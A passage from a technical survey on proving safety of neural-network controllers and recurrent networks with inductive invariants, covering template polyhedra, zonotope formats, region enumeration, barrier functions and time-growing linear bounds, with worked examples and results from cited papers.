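Sankaranarayanan and colleagues force the analysis to terminate by limiting how often each offset can change. They keep one polyhedron per program location and enlarge it as they find new states. Once an offset has changed a fixed number of times, three in their experiments, they remove its direction from the template. In cruise control, this would soon drop the upper bound on the front car's position. However, the smallest distance can also change for dozens of steps while the agent brakes, so the rule might drop the bound that the safety proof needs.

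The proofs use hundreds of polyhedra because one would not be enough. If v is how much faster the agent's car is, the distance shrinks by 0.1v in each step. Any single polyhedron of the hand-made template that includes a positive v also includes a state with the largest v and the smallest distance, and the next state's distance is then below the bound. A direction that combines distance and speed would exclude this state, but the template has none, and the union of many polyhedra compensates for that.

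### Finding directions automatically

Bacci and colleagues designed one template by hand for cruise control and used it for all 22 agents. This worked because the useful directions came from the environment, where only the distance matters for safety, and not from the individual networks. For a less familiar system, the directions may be hard to guess, and missing one can make the proof fail. *Automatic Modular Abstractions for Template Numerical Constraints* (2010) gives the example of a program in which y is always 2x. An analysis with general polyhedra finds this relation, but one with templates finds it only if someone has supplied the direction 2x − y. The paper mentions a suggestion to run an analysis with general polyhedra first and take the facet directions that stay the same from step to step.

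Sankaranarayanan and colleagues collect directions from the initial condition, from the conditions under which each transition applies, and from the property they want to prove. They then add support vectors. In one example, the system can take two kinds of steps:

(x, y) → (x + 2y, 1 − y) or (x, y) → (x + 1, y + 2).

The condition x ≥ 0 is not inductive, because the first step makes x negative if y is negative enough. The support vector of x for this step is x + 2y. Adding x + 2y ≥ 0 makes the set inductive, since the first step turns x + 2y into x + 2, and the second step only increases both x and x + 2y. A ReLU network has a different matrix for each pattern of active neurons, so the same rule could produce very many support vectors.

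Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues (2017), in *Counterexample-guided Refinement of Template Polyhedra*, let failed proofs supply the directions. Their systems are hybrid automata, which switch between modes that each allow a certain range of velocities. They contain no neural networks. The method works as follows:

1. Enclose the reachable states with the current template, which may be empty at the start, and look for a sequence of modes that leads to an unsafe one.
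2. Check whether the real system can follow this sequence. If it can, the system is unsafe.
3. If it cannot, find a chain of half-spaces, one for each mode in the sequence. The first contains all states reachable in the first mode, each of the others contains everything reachable from the one before, and the last shows that the system cannot enter the unsafe mode.
4. Add the directions of these half-spaces to the templates of their modes and start again.

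After step 4 the new enclosures lie inside the half-spaces, so the same sequence of modes can't appear again, no matter how long the system stays in each mode. Bogomolov and colleagues prove that for their class of systems, apart from some degenerate cases, such half-spaces exist for every sequence that the real system cannot follow. The half-spaces can be found by convex optimization.

The experiments compared an empty starting template with an octagonal one. Each mode has its own template, so the table gives the total number of directions across all modes. All systems in the table are safe, and the time limit was 24 hours.

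| System | Directions found from an empty template | Time | Octagonal directions at the start | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 4 cars | 24 | 0.4 s | 512 | 0.9 s |
| Cruise control, 5 cars | 64 | 1.1 s | 1,600 | time limit |
| Cruise control, 7 cars | 384 | 573 s | 12,544 | time limit |
| Clock synchronization, 3 components | 18 | 0.2 s | 864 | time limit |
| Clock synchronization, 17 components | 578 | 240 s | 27,774 | time limit |

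The octagonal runs fail in the same way as the octagons for the learned cruise controller. Bogomolov and colleagues found that these runs never reach a false counterexample and keep producing larger regions. On unsafe versions of the clock systems, the octagonal template was often faster because the search reached a real counterexample before any false ones.

Extending this method to neural networks is difficult because it relies on convex sets of reachable states. An agent that brakes in one part of a polyhedron and accelerates in another can split a convex set into two pieces, and a single half-space may not separate both pieces from the unsafe states. Bacci and colleagues leave automatic refinement to future work.

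### Templates for policies that choose at random

Some agents choose their actions at random, with probabilities that the network computes from the state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) bounds the probability that such an agent reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The method does not produce an inductive invariant, but the paper compares boxes and octagons as templates on cruise control and the bouncing ball, and includes a third type of template on cruise control.

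For each polyhedron, the method computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each action. If the gap between them is larger than a threshold for some action, it splits the polyhedron along one of its template directions. It samples 1,000 states and looks for the cut that best separates states where the action is likely from states where it is not. The polyhedra become the states of a finite model with ranges of probabilities, and solving this model gives an upper bound on the risk. To save time, the method can merge a new polyhedron into an earlier one that contains it.

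For the third type of template, Bacci and Parker chose directions that follow the boundaries where the network's preferred action changes. The results for seven steps of cruise control are upper bounds on the probability of a crash, with running times in minutes:

| Merging | Threshold | Boxes | Octagons | Fitted templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.33 | 0.084 (85) | 0.078 (60) | 0.47 (70) |
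| yes | 0.5 | 0.62 (29) | 0.12 (30) | 0.53 (34) |
| no | 0.33 | 0.040 (176) | 0.031 (152) | 0.038 (113) |
| no | 0.5 | 0.17 (64) | 0.12 (52) | 0.16 (48) |

Octagons gave the best bound in every row. Their weakness in the earlier cruise control experiment does not matter here, because a seven-step analysis does not need a set that is closed under the system's transitions. The fitted templates were the fastest without merging but gave the worst bound in the first row. Bacci and Parker suspect that these templates produce large polyhedra that eventually overlap with the unsafe states. Directions that describe the network's decisions well may separate safe states from unsafe ones poorly.

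For the bouncing ball, with a large set of starting states and merging, boxes gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the risk of failure within 20 steps, which is too loose to be useful. Octagons gave a bound of 0, which proves that the agent is safe for those 20 steps, and took 33 minutes instead of 30.

### More facets in continuous time

In continuous time, checking that a box or a parallelotope is invariant only requires bounds on the velocity at each face. Harapanahalli and Coogan extend this check to polytopes (bounded polyhedra) with any number of facets. In their earlier example, an object with position p and velocity v moves under the force −2p − 3v, and no box is invariant. One remedy was to tilt the box. Another is to keep the box |p|, |v| ≤ 1 and add the condition |p + v| ≤ 1, which cuts off two corners and leaves a hexagon.

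They treat the three quantities as the variables of a new system:

y₁ = p, y₂ = v, y₃ = p + v.

The hexagon then corresponds to the box |y₁|, |y₂|, |y₃| ≤ 1 in three dimensions. Only points with y₃ = y₁ + y₂ represent real states, and they form a plane through the box. Checking whole faces would fail because they include points outside this plane. On the face y₁ = 1, for example, y₂ could be 1, so the position would be increasing.

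The remedy is to shrink each face to a smaller box that still contains the part of the plane on that face. On the face y₁ = 1, the relation gives y₂ = y₃ − 1, which is at most 0, so the velocity v is never positive there and the position cannot increase. If no facet can move outward when checked this way, the polytope is invariant. As with boxes, the check takes one evaluation of an embedding system, which now has two variables for each pair of facets.

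The result also depends on how the computer recovers p and v from the three lifted variables. On the plane, (p, v) = (y₁, y₂) and (p, v) = (y₁, y₃ − y₁) are the same, but interval bounds also cover points off the plane, where the formulas differ. For the hexagon, the upper bounds on the outward velocity are:

| Facet | p = 1 | v = 1 | p + v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Standard formula (pseudoinverse) | 0 | −1 | −1.33 |
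| p = y₁, v = y₃ − y₁ | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Both formulas prove that the hexagon is invariant, but on a harder system one might succeed where the other fails. Harapanahalli and Coogan write such formulas as a family with adjustable parameters and search for good parameter values. They found this search crucial in practice.

### Training a controller to fit a polytope

The methods so far start from a finished controller and look for a set that is invariant under it. Harapanahalli and Coogan also choose the polytope first and then train the network until the polytope is invariant.

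The training objective has a penalty for each facet,

ReLU(upper bound on the outward velocity + ε),

where ε is a small margin. The penalty is zero when the facet moves inward by at least ε. Training adjusts the network's weights and the parameters of the recovery formula together, and it can also include an ordinary objective, such as imitating another controller. After each training step the program repeats the invariance check, and it stops when the check succeeds. Training may fail to reach this point. If it succeeds, the last check is a proof for the trained network, and no separate verification is necessary.

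One experiment uses a segway with three state variables: the tilt angle, its rate of change, and the speed. The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and learns to imitate a linear controller. All 11 physical parameters may be wrong by up to 2%, and the program splits the set of possible errors into 2,048 boxes to get tighter bounds. Setup took 139 seconds and training took 11.4 seconds. FI-ODE, a method that trains a network and then checks many samples on the boundary of an invariant set, took 2,758 seconds.

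FI-ODE's invariant set has about a hundred times the volume of Harapanahalli and Coogan's polytope, 0.158 compared with 0.00152. They suspect that this is because FI-ODE can shape its set during training, while their polytope stays fixed. The segway polytope has three pairs of facets in three dimensions, so it is a parallelotope, and the example does not test the use of additional facets.

The second experiment does. A platoon of vehicles moves along a line, and all of them use the same network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Every third vehicle measures its own position and speed, and the others only measure theirs relative to their neighbours. Each acceleration may be off by up to 10%. The polytope bounds p, v and p + v for each vehicle. Times are in seconds:

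| Vehicles | 4 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 8 | 20 | 32 | 44 | 56 |
| Lifted variables | 12 | 30 | 48 | 66 | 84 |
| Setup | 35.8 | 64.4 | 128 | 264 | 478 |
| Training | 6.9 | 57.7 | 170 | 408 | 1,040 |

The largest platoon has 56 state variables and took about 25 minutes, including setup. A grid of boxes would be infeasible in that many dimensions, and an octagon template would have 6,272 directions. The polytope needs only 168 because none of its facets combines variables of different vehicles, but the user has to know that these directions are enough.

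Harapanahalli and Coogan trained these networks only for invariance. Their experiment therefore shows that the method can handle many variables, but not how much performance a controller would lose by having to fit the polytope. The training method also doesn't help with a controller that is already trained.

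## Arbitrary polyhedra and their unions

Without a template, a polyhedron can have any facets, and these can be derived from the ReLU network itself. Such a network is affine (linear plus a constant) on each of finitely many polyhedral regions. It therefore maps a polyhedron to a finite union of polyhedra, and the preimage of a polyhedron (the set of inputs that the network maps into it) is also such a union. If the environment is linear, one can compute successors and predecessors exactly.

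### A controller with two neurons

Suppose a controller outputs a = 0.6 − 0.25 · (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), and the environment computes x′ = y and y′ = 0.5y + a. The two neurons add up to |x|, so

(x′, y′) = (y, 0.6 + 0.5y − 0.25|x|).

One neuron is active where x is positive and the other where x is negative, which gives two regions, each with its own affine map. Let Safe be the square |x|, |y| ≤ 1. Both halves of the square map onto the same parallelogram, with corners (1, 1.1), (1, 0.85), (−1, −0.15) and (−1, 0.1). Part of it lies above y = 1, so Safe is not inductive.

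To find the states that leave Safe, we work backwards in each region. For x ≥ 0, the condition y′ ≤ 1 becomes y ≤ 0.8 + 0.5x, and for x ≤ 0 it becomes y ≤ 0.8 − 0.5x. The other bounds always hold. What remains is the square with a notch cut into its top edge:

|x|, |y| ≤ 1 and y ≤ 0.8 + 0.5|x|.

This set is the union of two polyhedra, one for each region, and it is inductive. The successors of its states lie in Safe because we removed every state that leaves Safe in one step, and they miss the notch because y′ ≤ 0.6 + 0.5|y| = 0.6 + 0.5|x′|. It is also the largest inductive invariant inside Safe, since every state in the notch becomes unsafe in one step.

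If the initial states include (−0.4, 1) and (0.4, 1), no convex set can prove this system safe, because any convex set containing both points also contains their midpoint (0, 1), which moves to (1, 1.1). That rules out single boxes, template polyhedra and ellipsoids. A union of three boxes works, with one covering the square up to y = 0.8 and two filling the top where |x| ≥ 0.4. This union leaves out some safe states between the steps and the slanted edges of the notch.

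### How many regions a network has

An input's activation pattern is the list of neurons that are active at that input. N neurons allow 2ᴺ patterns, but most never occur. In the example, the two neurons are never active together. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and N lines divide the plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 pieces. Neurons in later layers switch along lines that bend wherever they cross an earlier neuron's boundary.

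In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Vincent and Schwager (2022) estimate that there are roughly Nⁿ patterns for n inputs. The table compares this estimate with exact counts for two-input networks from their paper and from *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023).

| Network | Neurons | Possible patterns | Nⁿ | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
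| Controller for a moving object | 12 | 4,096 | 144 | 32 |
| Random weights | 20 | 1 million | 400 | 166 |
| Model of an oscillator | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1,600 | 248 |
| Approximation of cos x₁ + sin x₂ | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1,600 | 829 |
| Ten steps of the oscillator model | 400 | about 10¹²⁰ | 160,000 | 33,946 |

The estimate is too high in every row, though far closer than 2ᴺ. It also depends heavily on the number of inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons and five inputs, Nⁿ is 2.4 trillion. Looking several steps ahead also increases the number of regions. In the last row, ten copies of a network with 248 regions have 137 times as many.

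### Storing a polyhedron

How much computation each operation takes depends on how a program stores the polyhedra. It can list the inequalities or the vertices, and either list may be far longer than the other. For example, a cube in n dimensions is defined by 2n inequalities but has 2ⁿ vertices.

Other formats describe a polyhedron as the image of a simpler set. A zonotope is the set of all points

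c + z₁g₁ + … + zₘgₘ, with every zᵢ between −1 and 1.

The vectors gᵢ are the generators of the zonotope, which is always symmetric about its centre c. A constrained zonotope adds linear equations between the coefficients, so it need not be symmetric. For example, (z₁, z₂) ranges over a square, but adding a third coefficient and the equation z₁ + z₂ + z₃ = −1 prevents z₁ + z₂ from exceeding 0, which leaves half of the square. Star sets, which the reachability tool NNV uses, are similar but restrict the coefficients by linear inequalities.

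A hybrid zonotope also has coefficients that can only be −1 or 1. For example, the numbers 2b + z, where b is −1 or 1 and z lies between −1 and 1, form two separate intervals, from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3. With m binary coefficients, a hybrid zonotope is a union of up to 2ᵐ constrained zonotopes.

| Format | Linear image | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | cheap if the map is invertible, otherwise possibly exponential | cheap | needs a list of polyhedra |
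| Vertices | cheap | possibly exponential | needs a list of polyhedra |
| Constrained zonotopes, star sets | cheap | cheap | needs a list of sets |
| Hybrid zonotopes | cheap | cheap | cheap, adds binary coefficients |

Non-invertible maps are common in ReLU networks because inactive neurons discard information. For these maps, the program has to eliminate variables from the inequalities, which can produce exponentially many new inequalities. Intersecting polyhedra can similarly produce exponentially many vertices. The simplex given by xᵢ ≥ 0 and x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ n has only n + 1 vertices, and so does the one given by xᵢ ≤ 1 and x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ 0, but their intersection is the unit cube, which has 2ⁿ vertices.

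### When containment is hard

Testing whether the successors lie in the candidate is easy if the candidate is a single polyhedron given by inequalities. For each region and each inequality, a linear program maximizes the left-hand side over the successors of the candidate's points in that region. With R regions and m inequalities, this takes at most R · m linear programs. The mixed-integer approach of the previous section needs only one program per inequality, but the solver has to search through the regions.

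If a program has only the vertices of the outer polyhedron and only the inequalities of the inner one, testing containment is coNP-complete, or as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. The test is at least as hard for constrained zonotopes and star sets, because lists of vertices and lists of inequalities both convert quickly to these formats. Containment is coNP-complete even for two ordinary zonotopes.

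Checking whether a set lies inside a union of polyhedra is hard even when the set and the polyhedra are all boxes, because a method that could always do this quickly would also solve the satisfiability problem quickly. That problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies a logical formula made of clauses such as "p or not q". If 0 represents false and 1 represents true, each assignment is a corner of the unit cube, and this clause fails at the corners in the box p ≤ 0.5, q ≥ 0.5. Each clause has such a box, and together the boxes cover the whole cube exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

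### Reachable polyhedral marching

Vincent and Schwager's algorithm lists the regions of a ReLU network one at a time:

1. Run the network on one input and record its activation pattern.
2. Each neuron's sign gives a linear inequality on the input. Collect these inequalities and use linear programs to discard the redundant ones. The rest describe the region.
3. For each facet of the region, find the neurons that switch there. Switching them gives the activation pattern of the region on the other side.
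4. Repeat from step 2 for every new pattern.

Every region can be reached from every other by crossing facets, so the algorithm finds them all. It outputs each region as soon as it has computed it, whereas earlier exact methods worked through the network layer by layer and produced no regions until the end. This helps most when a property is false. On two ACAS Xu networks that violate a safety property, the algorithm found a violation in 0.01 seconds, and the next fastest tool needed 0.70 and 1.49 seconds. On two networks that satisfy it, a layer-by-layer method was about twice as fast.

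Once the regions and their affine maps are known, there are two ways to compute an invariant set. One starts with all allowed states and repeatedly removes those that leave the current set. For the square with the notch, the second round removes nothing, so the search stops. On the rotating system, it stops after one round and produces the octagon behind the two-step induction proof. In general, the search may run forever, and the current set need not be inductive until it stops.

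The other way starts with a small invariant set and enlarges it. In each region, Vincent and Schwager look for a fixed point, a state that maps to itself. The two-neuron example has only one, (0.8, 0.8). If nearby states converge to the fixed point, standard methods for linear systems give an invariant polyhedron around it that fits inside the region. The algorithm then adds all states that enter this polyhedron in one step, then those that enter the larger set, and so on. The set is inductive after every round, so the user can stop at any time. For a safety proof, the user would keep only safe states in each round and stop once the set contains Init. Vincent and Schwager instead compute regions of attraction, sets of states that converge to the fixed point.

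The search is faster if the network is a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse. The preimage of a connected set is then connected, so the algorithm can start inside the preimage and stop exploring wherever it leaves the preimage. A sufficient condition is that, for each k, the determinant of the first k rows and columns of the affine map's matrix is nonzero and has the same sign in every region. The two-neuron example is not a homeomorphism, because it folds the plane along the line x = 0, and its matrices have determinants of 0.25 and −0.25. Several of the trained networks in the paper met the condition without being designed to.

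| System | Regions | Set computed | Polyhedra in the set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 248 | states that reach the initial set within 10 steps | not given | 1 minute |
| Pendulum with a motor | 217 | control invariant set | 958 | 10 hours |
| Taxiing aircraft | 93,298 | two regions of attraction, 51 steps | 13,805 | 44 hours for the regions alone |

For the oscillator, the algorithm explored only 2,735 of the 33,946 regions of the ten-step network. Without the homeomorphism property, the computation took 16 minutes. The first method produced the pendulum's set and stopped after 61 rounds. The set has three separate pieces. In the middle piece, the motor is strong enough to keep the pendulum from falling all the way down. In the other two, the motor can hold the pendulum to one side of its lowest position but cannot lift it back up.

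The aircraft example has only two state variables, the distance from the centre line and the heading error, but the controller steers from camera images. To model the closed loop, Vincent and Schwager used one network that predicts the image from the state and another that predicts the motion. The result is exact for this chain of networks, but it does not account for errors in the predicted images or motion.

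### Comparing the network with a trusted controller

Engineers often train a network to imitate a controller that is safe but slow. In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) use the slow controller's invariant set instead of searching for a new one.

Suppose the environment computes x′ = x + a, and the trusted controller chooses a = −0.5x. On the box |x| ≤ 1, the next state satisfies |x′| ≤ 0.5. The box therefore stays inductive for any other controller whose action differs from the trusted controller's by at most 0.5 everywhere in the box, so bounding this difference is enough to prove invariance.

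Their trusted controller is a form of model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimization problem at every step. If the environment is linear, they can describe this controller exactly with linear constraints and binary variables, just as they can describe a ReLU network. A single mixed-integer linear program then finds the largest difference between the two over a polyhedron of states.

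They tested this on a power converter with two state variables, current and voltage. The trusted controller tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in its action. The network has two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and its action never differs from the trusted controller's by more than 0.073. It therefore keeps the converter within its limits from every state where the trusted controller's planning problem has a solution. To make the state settle as well, a simple linear controller takes over near the target.

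The solving time grew exponentially with the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer, but unlike the size of a grid of boxes, it does not depend directly on the number of state variables. Statistical testing is an alternative, but Schwan and colleagues cite a study that needed roughly 500 hours to establish stability with 99% probability for a problem of similar size. A weakness of the comparison method is that a safe network fails the test if it behaves differently from the trusted controller.

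### The whole network as one set

Ortiz and colleagues encode a network without listing its regions. They start with the graph of one ReLU neuron, the set of all its input-output pairs. For inputs between −a and a, the graph consists of a flat segment from (−a, 0) to (0, 0) and a sloping one from (0, 0) to (a, a). Both segments are edges of a parallelogram whose fourth corner is (0, a). One shifted copy of this parallelogram intersects the original only along the flat edge, and another only along the sloping edge. A binary coefficient selects which copy to intersect with the original, and the segments given by its two values together form the graph.

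A network with N neurons needs 4N continuous generators, N binary generators and 3N equations. Each neuron has two equations of its own and one for its connections. The encoding grows linearly with N, although the number of regions may grow much faster. It does not depend on the input set, so it can be reused for many checks.

If the environment is linear, the set of successors is again a hybrid zonotope, and each step adds the same number of generators. Ortiz and colleagues computed five steps for the 12-neuron controller in the table of region counts. The result had 60 binary generators, so there were 2⁶⁰ possible combinations of their values. Only eight satisfied the equations, and the difficulty is finding these few. Even testing whether a hybrid zonotope is empty is NP-complete, and checking whether one contains another requires a mixed-integer linear program. *Neural Network Verification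 with PyRAT* (2024) reports that the hybrid zonotopes in the verifier PyRAT work only for small networks so far.

In *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, Chung and Kousik (2025) apply this encoding to invariance. They choose a non-convex candidate set and train a controller until the set is inductive. They check this by intersecting the set of successors with the complement of the candidate. If the intersection is empty, no step leaves the candidate. Otherwise, a second program measures how far the candidate would have to shrink before the intersection became empty, and training uses a simplified version of this measure to adjust the weights.

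The test system is an object whose next position is p + 0.1v and next velocity is v + 0.1a. The candidate is the union of two convex sets, each of which some controller can make invariant. A network with three hidden neurons, initialized with a bad policy, passed the check after 625 training steps, which took 12.6 seconds. Representing just the region outside the candidate required 84 continuous and 22 binary generators. In a separate test without a control loop, the method took 48 seconds to change a 240-neuron network so that its outputs avoided an unsafe square.

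Chung and Kousik report that the invariance experiment was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. They also see no general way to choose a set that some controller can make invariant when the environment is nonlinear or learned. The method can therefore fail because the set was poorly chosen, even if a suitable one exists.

### Finding the set by linear programming

Most work from 2025 and 2026 with these formats computes reachable sets for a fixed number of steps, and little of it computes invariant sets. The survey by Marzari and colleagues shows a similar gap in policy verification generally. All but one of the formal methods in its main table analyse one decision at a time, and the exception relies on functions that decrease over time rather than on sets of polyhedra.

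In *Invariant Set Estimation for Piecewise Affine Dynamical Systems* (2024), Samanipour and Poonawala use a ReLU network to model the whole control loop in continuous time. They look for a function h that is affine on each of the network's regions and continuous across their borders. The invariant set is the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0, which is a union of polyhedra with at most one per region.

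To make the set invariant, they require

ḣ(x) + α · h(x) > 0

at every state, where ḣ is the rate at which h changes along the system's path and α is a positive constant. On the boundary of the set, h is zero, so it must be increasing there and the state cannot leave. Within a region, both h and ḣ are affine, so it is enough to check the condition at the region's vertices. The values that describe h appear only linearly, and a linear program can find them.

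For example, consider ẋ = −x with the regions −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and let h(x) = 0.5 − |x|. With α = 1, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.5 at the vertices −1, 0 and 1. This proves that |x| ≤ 0.5 is invariant.

The linear program also makes h positive at as many inner vertices as possible and negative at the edge of the domain, so that the set does not extend to states outside the model. If the program cannot satisfy these conditions, the algorithm splits regions and tries again.

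The choice of α matters because the condition applies to every state in the domain, although invariance depends only on the boundary of the set. Different values of α give different sets. Earlier versions of the method kept only the largest set, but *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (Samanipour and Poonawala, 2026) keeps them all and takes their union. The union of invariant sets is invariant, and the pointwise maximum of the functions h describes it, so the union requires no further optimization.

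The 2026 paper also covers nonlinear environments. Its linear program allows the velocity in each region to differ from the network's prediction by any vector in a small polyhedron. The method then tests the resulting set against the real equations, one facet at a time. If a facet fails, the method enlarges the allowed error in that region and solves the linear program again. In simulations of a pendulum and a cart-pole with limited motors, the unions were larger than the sets from any single α.

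This method avoids the hard containment problem but still needs the regions and their vertices. For the taxiing aircraft, Vincent and Schwager estimate that an older method of the same kind would need a linear program with about 400,000 variables, after a preparation step that requires even more computation.

### Smooth activations and nonlinear environments

Exact computation also fails when the network or the environment contains smooth curves. Networks with sigmoid activations, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), do not have affine regions. Polynomial zonotopes are more flexible sets whose boundaries can curve because they allow products of the coefficients, but *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that even they cannot equal the graph of a sigmoid over an interval. Any polynomial zonotope can be described by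 finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. The sigmoid's graph cannot, because such a description would make the exponential function algebraic.

As with boxes, a loose enclosure of the successors can still prove invariance if the successors stay far enough inside the boundary. In the two-neuron example, they stay at least 0.2 below the edges of the notch, measured vertically, so a somewhat loose enclosure would still avoid the notch. The top edge has no such margin, because (0.4, 1) moves to (1, 1), which lies on that edge. A user could lower the edge slightly, provided the smaller candidate is still inductive and contains Init. Using enclosures may therefore prevent us from finding the largest invariant set.

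Enlarging a set backwards requires an under-approximation of its preimage, which contains only states that certainly enter the set. If the computed preimage is too large, it may include states that never enter the set, and the result need not be inductive. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) gives three algorithms for computing under-approximations with ReLU controllers and nonlinear environments. They bound the environment's equations above and below with piecewise linear functions and encode the result as a mixed-integer linear program.

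They use the resulting sets to prove that a system reaches a goal within a fixed number of steps, not to build invariants. But if the goal set were inductive, and each new set contained only states guaranteed to enter the previous one, the union would also be an inductive invariant. The same argument justifies the backward growth in Vincent and Schwager's method, and it does not require exact preimages.

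## Bounds that grow with time, for recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence of inputs, such as the sounds in a recording. At each step it computes the values of its neurons from the current input and the values stored in its memory units, then stores the new values for the next step. The stored values make up the hidden state. Bollig describes such a network as an automaton with infinitely many states.

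The networks in the earlier sections need an inductive invariant because an environment feeds the results of their actions back to them. A recurrent network needs one even without an environment, because its hidden state changes with every input. The inputs act like disturbances, and whether an output can exceed a limit depends on which hidden states can occur. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU recurrent network with a sigmoid output, whether some input sequence produces an output of at least 0.5.

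The question becomes decidable for ReLU networks if we fix the number of steps. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) unrolls the network by connecting one copy for each step, which gives a feed-forward network with the same outputs. A network of 100 neurons that reads 180 inputs becomes one with 18,000 neurons, and in the worst case the verification time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

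### One memory unit

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid the copies by bounding each memory unit with straight lines in time. In their main example, a single unit stores a value m, which is 0 at step t = 1. At each step the network computes

v = ReLU(m + x), with −3 ≤ x ≤ 3,

outputs v, and stores it as the next m. They want to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps.

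No constant upper bound on m is inductive, because m can grow by 3 at every step. The bound m ≤ 3(t − 1) grows with it:

- Base case: at t = 1, m is 0 and so is the bound.
- Step: if m ≤ 3(t − 1) at step t, then v ≤ 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the bound for step t + 1.

The output is therefore at most 3t, or 15 at step 5.

If we treat t as a state variable, the bound describes a wedge in the plane of t and m, and no step leaves this wedge. But the wedge proves the output safe only up to step 5. At step 6 the bound is 18, and six inputs of 3 produce an output of 18.

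To check the bound automatically, Jacoby and colleagues build a feed-forward network in which m and t are additional inputs. This adds only one neuron, t, however long the sequence is. A verifier then answers two queries. For inductiveness, it searches for values with m ≤ 3(t − 1) and v > 3t. For safety, it searches for values with m ≤ 3(t − 1), 1 ≤ t ≤ 5 and v ≥ 16. Neither query has a solution, which completes the proof. A solution to the safety query might have been a false alarm, because a hidden state can satisfy the bound without ever occurring.

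### Searching for the slopes

For a single unit, binary search finds a suitable slope α in the bound m ≤ α(t − 1). If the inductiveness query has a solution, the line is too low and the search raises α; if only the safety query has one, the line is too high and the search lowers α. In the example, the bound is inductive if α ≥ 3 and safe if 4α + 3 < 16, so any slope with 3 ≤ α < 3.25 works.

Units in the same layer affect each other, so raising one unit's slope can invalidate another unit's bound. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use a mixed-integer linear program to compute all of a layer's slopes at once, keeping the upper and lower lines close to each other. The program must include every time step, but only for one layer. They add constraints that force tighter slopes and solve the program again if the resulting bounds are too loose to prove the property. For networks with several recurrent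 layers, they work through one layer at a time, starting from the input.

### Experiments on speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks to recognize which of 20 people is speaking. Each network has about 220 neurons, with one or two recurrent layers followed by five ordinary layers of 32 neurons each. They chose 25 input vectors of 40 numbers each and repeated each vector for 2 to 20 steps. The property to verify is that changing every number by up to 0.01 at each step never makes the network rank the second most likely speaker above the most likely one.

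The RnnVerify tool proved 1,919 of the 2,850 properties, or 67%. The median time was 5.39 seconds and the longest was 5,701 seconds. The table gives the number of inputs, out of 25, for which RnnVerify proved the property. "4 + 2" means four memory units in the first recurrent layer and two in the second.

| Steps | 2 units | 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 + 2 | 4 + 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
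| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 25 | 2 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 | 25 | 25 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 2 |

The other 931 results are inconclusive, since the networks may be robust in those cases too. Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline over longer sequences to the lines, which keep rising while the neurons' actual values usually don't increase much.

RNSVerify, the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues, could not handle the other networks, so the comparison with RnnVerify used a smaller one with a single hidden layer. Both tools proved every property for up to 20 steps, but RNSVerify slowed down much more as the sequences got longer. With 180 steps, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

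### What the lines cannot express

In many memory units, the stored value levels off. Suppose the unit in the example keeps only half of its stored value at each step, so that v = ReLU(0.5m + x). Since 0.5 · 6 + 3 = 6, the box 0 ≤ m ≤ 6 is an inductive invariant that holds at every step. The template cannot express this box, because every line α(t − 1) passes through zero at t = 1. The lowest line that passes the inductiveness check has slope 3, so at step 20 it allows stored values up to 57. Adding a free constant to the template would let it express the flat bound m ≤ 6.

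A constant does not help when the stored value oscillates. If v = ReLU(3 − m), the stored value alternates between 0 and 3. A linear upper bound that allows 3 at all even steps also allows 3 at the odd steps in between, so the bounds cannot show that the value is 0 at those steps.

Linear bounds also fit badly when a unit's value grows at an increasing rate. Jacoby and colleagues add a second recurrent layer to their example, with a unit that sums the outputs of the first. Those outputs are at most 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, so the sum is at most 45 after five steps. The paper bounds the stored sum by 9(t − 1). This bound holds for all five steps and would prove that the output stays below 60.

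But this bound is not inductive. At t = 4 it allows a stored sum of 27, and the first layer can add 12, giving 39, which exceeds the 36 allowed at the next step. The true stored sum at t = 4 is at most 18, so this is a counterexample to induction. The smallest slope that makes the bound inductive over the first four steps is 12. With that slope, the bound allows an output of 12 · 4 + 15 = 63 at step 5, so the proof fails. The curve 1.5t(t − 1) is inductive and exact, but the method uses lines because most verifiers accept linear constraints.

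The template also bounds each unit separately, so it cannot relate units to each other. Consider two units in one layer, adapted from an example in the paper:

v₁ = ReLU(m₁ + m₂ − x), v₂ = ReLU(m₂ − m₁ + x), with −3 ≤ x ≤ 3.

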